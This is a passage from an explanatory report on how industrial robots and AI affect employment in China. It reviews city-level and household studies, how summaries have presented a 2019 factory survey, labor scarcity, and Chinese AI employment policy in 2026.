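Yet robots may also have protected jobs when orders fell. Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, compared Chinese cities during a slowdown in exports. They estimated that, for an average export shock, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of robot installations raised a city's employment by about 0.16 percentage points. The gain is small, but Giuntella and colleagues, who also measured robots by city, found a loss. As in Germany, studying places instead of firms does not always produce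 a negative result in China.

Results can also depend on how researchers measure exposure to robots. In *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026) used the household survey's 2014 to 2022 rounds and found that people whose jobs consisted largely of routine tasks had lower incomes, but people in provinces with more exposure to imported robots had higher incomes. A job's routine content indicates how easily a machine could replace the worker, while robot imports may also indicate that a province has modern, growing industries. These are associations, so robots may not have caused the higher incomes.

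### Relative losses and the national total

Like the local US estimate, the estimate by Giuntella and colleagues measures a gap between places, so even if it is exactly right, it does not mean that robots cut Chinese employment by 7 percent. If two cities' exposure differs by one standard deviation, robots might lower employment by 5.4 points in the more exposed city and leave the other unchanged. They might instead raise it by 1 point in the more exposed city and by 6.4 points in the other, whose factories supply parts to the first. The estimate would be −5.4 points in both cases.

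The method removes any gain or loss that all cities share in a given year, so it cannot distinguish between these cases. The national effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the local one.

Migration also complicates comparisons between cities with more and less exposure to robots. Giuntella and Wang found in 2019 that provinces with more robots attracted fewer migrants, although the published article reports no significant effect on where people work. If robots in Shenzhen discourage people from moving there, those people compete for jobs elsewhere, so the robots also affect the job market in the less exposed cities used for comparison.

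Unlike Acemoglu and Restrepo, Giuntella and colleagues do not use a trade model to estimate national job losses from local ones, so their study gives no national figure.

### What the later studies mean for the 2019 conclusion

The later studies make it much harder to infer from Cheng and colleagues' 2019 observations about dismissals that robots had displaced few people, though they do not dispute those observations.

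Giuntella and colleagues contradict the inference most directly. Their data run from 2010 to 2016, which includes the year of the factory survey, and they find that workers in exposed cities lost jobs. The results of Lin and of Zhu and colleagues also contradict the inference if displacement includes being pushed out of a formal job. In that sense, a worker who loses a factory job to a robot and takes informal work in a restaurant has been displaced, even though total employment is unchanged.

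Other results are compatible with it. Freeman and colleagues describe firms that grew after importing robots, and such firms would have had little reason to dismiss people. Ma and colleagues found a small gain in employment, which also fits. So do the findings of Chen and colleagues and of Linghu on total employment, though not their findings on informal work.

The low number of dismissals could also be accurate even if robots displaced workers, and the shift to insecure work suggests another way this could happen. A factory could let one-year contracts run out, fill the remaining posts through an agency, and truthfully report that it had dismissed nobody.

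## How the Chinese findings are used in debates on automation and AI

Researchers can cite the 2019 study without relying on its conclusion about displacement. Giuntella and colleagues, for example, cite it only as earlier work on how Chinese manufacturers adopted robots. Summaries for general readers put more emphasis on displacement and workers' attitudes, and often state the findings with more certainty than the study does.

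### How summaries present the 2019 study

When the study came out, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), where Li is a senior fellow, published an article about it. SIEPR's *Robot Inc* said robots are "not being used to replace current workers". Cheng and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their results "suggest" robots had displaced few workers, and their estimate for dismissals does not rule out a modest effect. SIEPR's statement also covers only current workers, and factories can cut jobs by not replacing people who quit.

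SIEPR added that Chinese workers see robots as a positive development, and the American Economic Association's *China's embrace of robots* (2019) also describes workers as welcoming the change. Cheng and colleagues described the general view of robots in China as positive, but they gave no figures for workers' opinions. When they explained workers' attitudes, they wrote of "tolerance", which does not necessarily mean that workers welcome robots, and they attributed it partly to weak unions.

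Some summaries contain errors. SCCEI opens its brief by claiming that China uses more robots than Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany combined, but in 2016 China had 19 percent of the world's robots and those four countries together had 53 percent. The claim resembles a correct one later in the brief, that China installed more new robots in 2019 than the next four countries combined. In a Chinese-language blog post for Caixin, a business news outlet, Xueling Yan described the firm-level analysis as a study of how robots affect firms, when it actually shows which kinds of firms have robots.

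Figures on the other side of the debate need the same care. Giuntella and colleagues repeat a report that Zhejiang, a coastal province south of Shanghai, replaced two million workers with robots between 2013 and 2015. Buyers across China bought about 162,000 robots in those three years. Even if all of them had gone to Zhejiang, each would have had to replace about 12 workers, so the two million probably includes workers replaced by other kinds of machinery.

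### Was Chinese labor plentiful or scarce?

One explanation for the 2019 findings is that workers displaced by robots can find other jobs in a fast-growing country with plenty of labor. Growth does help these workers because other employers are hiring, but plentiful labor hurts them because more people compete for each vacancy.

Li's own explanation is that companies and the government turned to robots because labor was becoming scarce. Li told SIEPR that wages were rising fast and the labor force was shrinking, although many people picture Chinese workers as cheap and robots as expensive. Li and three co-authors had already published an article, *The End of Cheap Chinese Labor*, in 2012.

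Other research supports the link between labor costs and robots. Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, compared neighboring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders, where minimum wages can differ although the local economies are similar. Minimum wages had almost no effect on robot adoption between 2004 and 2007. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage made a firm 0.11 percentage points more likely to adopt robots, or about one extra firm in every 900. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with faster-aging populations adopted more robots because, they argue, aging leaves fewer middle-aged workers for manual factory jobs.

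These studies explain why firms buy robots, but they don't show what happens to workers afterward. Labor costs also encourage robot use in the United States, where Acemoglu and Restrepo found job losses. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses plant-level data on robot imports from 1992 to 2021 to estimate that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raises robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to the average. Together, the American results suggest that expensive labor isn't enough to prevent displacement.

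High labor costs are different from labor shortages. If a factory cannot find anyone for a job at a wage it can afford, a robot that does the job displaces nobody. But if people want the job and a higher minimum wage makes them slightly more expensive than a robot, the robot displaces someone. It also saves the factory little money, so in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model it creates few new jobs.

The factory survey doesn't fully show which situation was more common in China. Employers with many resignations were more likely to have robots, which is consistent with a labor shortage. But most workers who had changed jobs left because they had found or wanted a better one, so much of the turnover was people moving between employers. A factory can struggle to keep staff because its rivals pay more, even if the country has enough workers.

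### What slower growth changes

A robot that displaces nobody when workers are scarce can add to layoffs when orders fall. Suppose a factory has work for 500 people but can find only 450, so it buys robots to do the work of the missing 50. Then orders fall by a fifth, leaving work for 400. If the factory keeps its robots running, it needs 350 people and lays off 100, instead of the 50 it would have laid off without the robots. This assumes that the robots don't help the factory keep customers. They might, since Ma and colleagues found that cities with more robots kept slightly more jobs when exports slowed.

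Weak demand also limits the productivity effect, which depends on people buying more when prices fall. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, surveyed the views of Chinese economists and found that many fear a downward spiral in which AI displaces workers and holds down wages, households spend less, and firms respond to weak sales by automating more.

A country can have too few factory workers and too many graduates, so high youth unemployment does not disprove Li's account of factory labor. According to jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, many Chinese graduates would rather stay unemployed than do exhausting manual work. Farquharson reports that openings for graduates are shrinking while the number of graduates keeps growing. A robot that fills an unwanted welding job does not reduce an unemployed accountant's job prospects, but accounting software might.

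Li told SIEPR that workers' attitudes could change, especially if the economy faltered. Li also expected Chinese manufacturing to remain strong if robots became cheap enough. That prediction doesn't extend to employment, since a country can keep its factories while fewer people work in them.

### Job gains in East Asia

In *Future Jobs*, the World Bank (2025) concluded that robots had increased manufacturing employment in East Asia and the Pacific, which the Bank defines to include China, because the productivity effect outweighed the displacement effect. According to the report's best-known figures, robots created jobs for about 2 million skilled workers between 2018 and 2022 and displaced about 1.4 million low-skilled ones.

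Those figures cover only formal workers in five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to which China does not belong. The World Bank's press release did not mention that the figures covered only five countries, so they read as if they applied to the whole region. The gain was 4.3 percent of skilled formal workers and the loss 3.3 percent of low-skilled ones, which implies a net gain of 0.6 million among roughly 89 million workers, or about 0.7 percent.

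Some workers can suffer large losses even when there is a small net gain in jobs, because a machine operator who loses a job usually can't take one as an engineer. The Bank found that robots pushed lower-skilled and older workers into informal employment, and several studies of Chinese households found similar effects. The Southeast Asian figures therefore show a pattern similar to the Chinese evidence, but they can't confirm how many jobs robots created or destroyed in China.

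### Do robots and AI have opposite effects?

At a June 2024 seminar on AI and employment held by Peking University's National School of Development, the economist Zhang Dandan suggested that robots seemed to raise manufacturing employment in China and lower it in the United States. She suggested that AI seemed to lower employment in China and raise it in the United States. The newsletter Geopolitechs published a transcript in English.

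Zhang gave an example of how automation can create factory work. Machines do about 90 percent of the polishing on wheel hubs for electric cars, but people still have to finish the edges and complicated shapes. A factory that polishes more hubs therefore needs more people for this low-skill work.

Zhang suggested that American advances in AI had created new demand. If AI makes illustrations cheaper, for instance, customers may order so many more that illustrators gain work. Hu Jiayin, another economist at the school, pointed out that American companies do more of the research behind AI, while Chinese companies concentrate on applying it to existing work, where it replaces people more directly.

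The contrast may come partly from the kinds of studies being compared. The best-known American evidence on robots covers whole local labor markets, while the American evidence on AI that Zhang mentioned covers individual firms. Firms that adopt a technology often grow even when it reduces jobs elsewhere, as studies of robots in the Netherlands and Spain found. A fair comparison would use studies of the same kind, either all of firms or all of local labor markets.

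The choice of which firms to study also matters. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an American study by Alderucci and colleagues in which firms that developed AI inventions increased employment about 25 percent faster. A company that invents AI may hire engineers while its customers use the invention to cut clerical jobs.

Li Lixing of Peking University (not Hongbin Li) disagreed with Zhang at the seminar, having found more positive effects in China. Li Lixing explained that listed companies tend to adopt technologies they expect to help them grow, so studies of these companies often find gains. A full assessment would also include companies that close, and whole occupations, cities and industries.

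### AI hiring, wages and entry-level jobs

Fang and colleagues found a positive link between AI hiring and wages in China. They collected about 1.6 million online advertisements for AI-related jobs and matched them by city to data from the China Family Panel Studies. Each additional 1,000 advertisements in a city was associated with wages about 0.2 to 0.3 percent higher. The average person in the sample lived in a city with 4,138 advertisements, so wages there would be roughly 1 percent higher than in a similar city with none. Women accounted for the gains, and the study found no clear effect on men's wages.

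This is compatible with Zhang's view that AI reduced employment, because Fang and colleagues studied only people with wage jobs. Someone who loses a job to AI drops out of the data. If those who drop out earned less than average, the average wage rises even if nobody gets a raise. The researchers adjusted for education, age and other characteristics, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

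The study's measure also captures demand for people who build or work with AI, which is different from the use of AI to do other people's work. The wage data end in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, so the study provides little evidence about the chatbots and AI agents that Chinese offices have adopted since.

More recently, in Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), Zhang said that employers around the world were holding back on hiring junior staff rather than dismissing existing staff. Zhang added that overall employment and unemployment rates had stayed stable, and that many workers who lost jobs soon found others. This was an expert's assessment in an interview and did not include an estimate of how many jobs had disappeared.

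A hiring freeze can shrink a workforce quickly without dismissals. If a fifth of a company's junior staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, about half the junior jobs are gone after three years.

Some companies do dismiss people. The Associated Press' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) describes a Beijing programmer, Fei Zhaojun, whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. The timing suggests that AI played a part, but one company's layoffs can't show how common such cases are.

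### From factory robots to office software

Acemoglu and Restrepo's distinction between displacement and productivity effects also applies to AI. If AI lets one translator do the work of four, clients must order four times as much translation to keep every translator employed. A translator in Chengdu told the Associated Press that pay in the industry had fallen by more than half, although helping to train an AI model had temporarily brought extra work.

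The estimates for robots do not apply to AI, since nobody can convert 3.3 jobs per robot into jobs per AI subscription. The workers at risk are also different. Robots mainly hurt Chinese workers with little schooling, while AI can do much of what programmers, translators and junior office workers learned in college. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to threaten office workers early in their careers (Wong 2026, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*).

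Li argued that factories bought robots because labor was scarce. That explanation applies less well to office work, since China has a growing surplus of graduates. Fang and colleagues group China with economies that have large labor surpluses, and they expect that AI may displace more workers in some Chinese regions for that reason.

AI can also spread faster than robots. A factory has to buy robots, install them and adapt its production line, while an office can start using a chatbot the same day. In the 2016 survey, 8.6 percent of manufacturers used robots. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, reported by the Associated Press, the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. Some of those companies may use AI only for minor tasks, so the figures are a better measure of how quickly firms have tried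 AI than of how much work it does.

This speed makes AI's effects harder to measure. Studies of robots could compare places with many robots to places with few, but offices everywhere use AI, so few places are largely without it. Researchers can count AI job advertisements instead of robots, but the counts are an imperfect measure of AI use. In Fang and colleagues' data, these advertisements peaked in 2018–2019 and had not recovered by 2024, even though more companies were using AI, perhaps because employers had begun to expect AI skills in ordinary jobs.

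Hongbin Li's CV (February 2026) lists no article on AI and jobs. The 2019 study is about machines that do physical work in factories, so it does not show Li's view of AI.

### Chinese policy and workers' attitudes in 2026

By 2026 Chinese officials were more cautious about AI than they had been about robots in 2019. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports asking influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. Sheehan describes these surveys as small and more like focus groups.

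On October 23, 2026, the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and employment. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks, including monitoring job risks and helping workers change occupations. In Farquharson's translation, the State Council tells local governments to "exercise prudence over the scope, intensity and pace of AI deployment" in labor-intensive industries. Officials had discussed the risks before, but Farquharson considers it new for a body of this rank to call so clearly for slower adoption.

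The government still wants AI to spread. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the State Council gives priority to industries that lack workers or have dangerous working conditions. Cheng and colleagues gave the same reasons for factories' use of robots. In 2019 officials treated the labor shortage as a national problem that justified robots in general. The new guidelines allow more for the possibility that one industry is short of workers while another has too many. They encourage but do not require companies to warn employees before a large AI rollout.

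Officials also hope that AI will create jobs. Xinhua cites a 789 percent year-on-year increase in new AI-related job postings on Maimai, a recruitment platform, for January to July 2026, but does not give the starting number. Such jobs may not suit displaced workers, since about 80 percent of the AI advertisements that Fang and colleagues describe required at least a bachelor's degree. The state promotes retraining for work such as labeling data for AI models, but some people on Chinese social media describe this work as repetitive and badly paid, with few prospects.

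*Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) describes proposals by Cai Fang, a leading Chinese labor economist, for more training, pensions for all older people and a move from minimum wages to living wages. The results of Fan and colleagues suggest that higher wage floors would give factories another reason to buy robots, so pensions and income support might protect workers with less risk of speeding up automation.

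In 2026 the Associated Press interviewed workers who had lost jobs to AI or feared that they would. But Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing, told the agency that people in China seemed far less hostile to AI than people elsewhere, and that many who worried about their jobs were eager to start AI businesses. This only loosely fits Li's remark that attitudes might change if the economy faltered. Growth has slowed, but the technology has also changed, and the reporters interviewed programmers and translators, while Cheng and colleagues had talked to factory workers.
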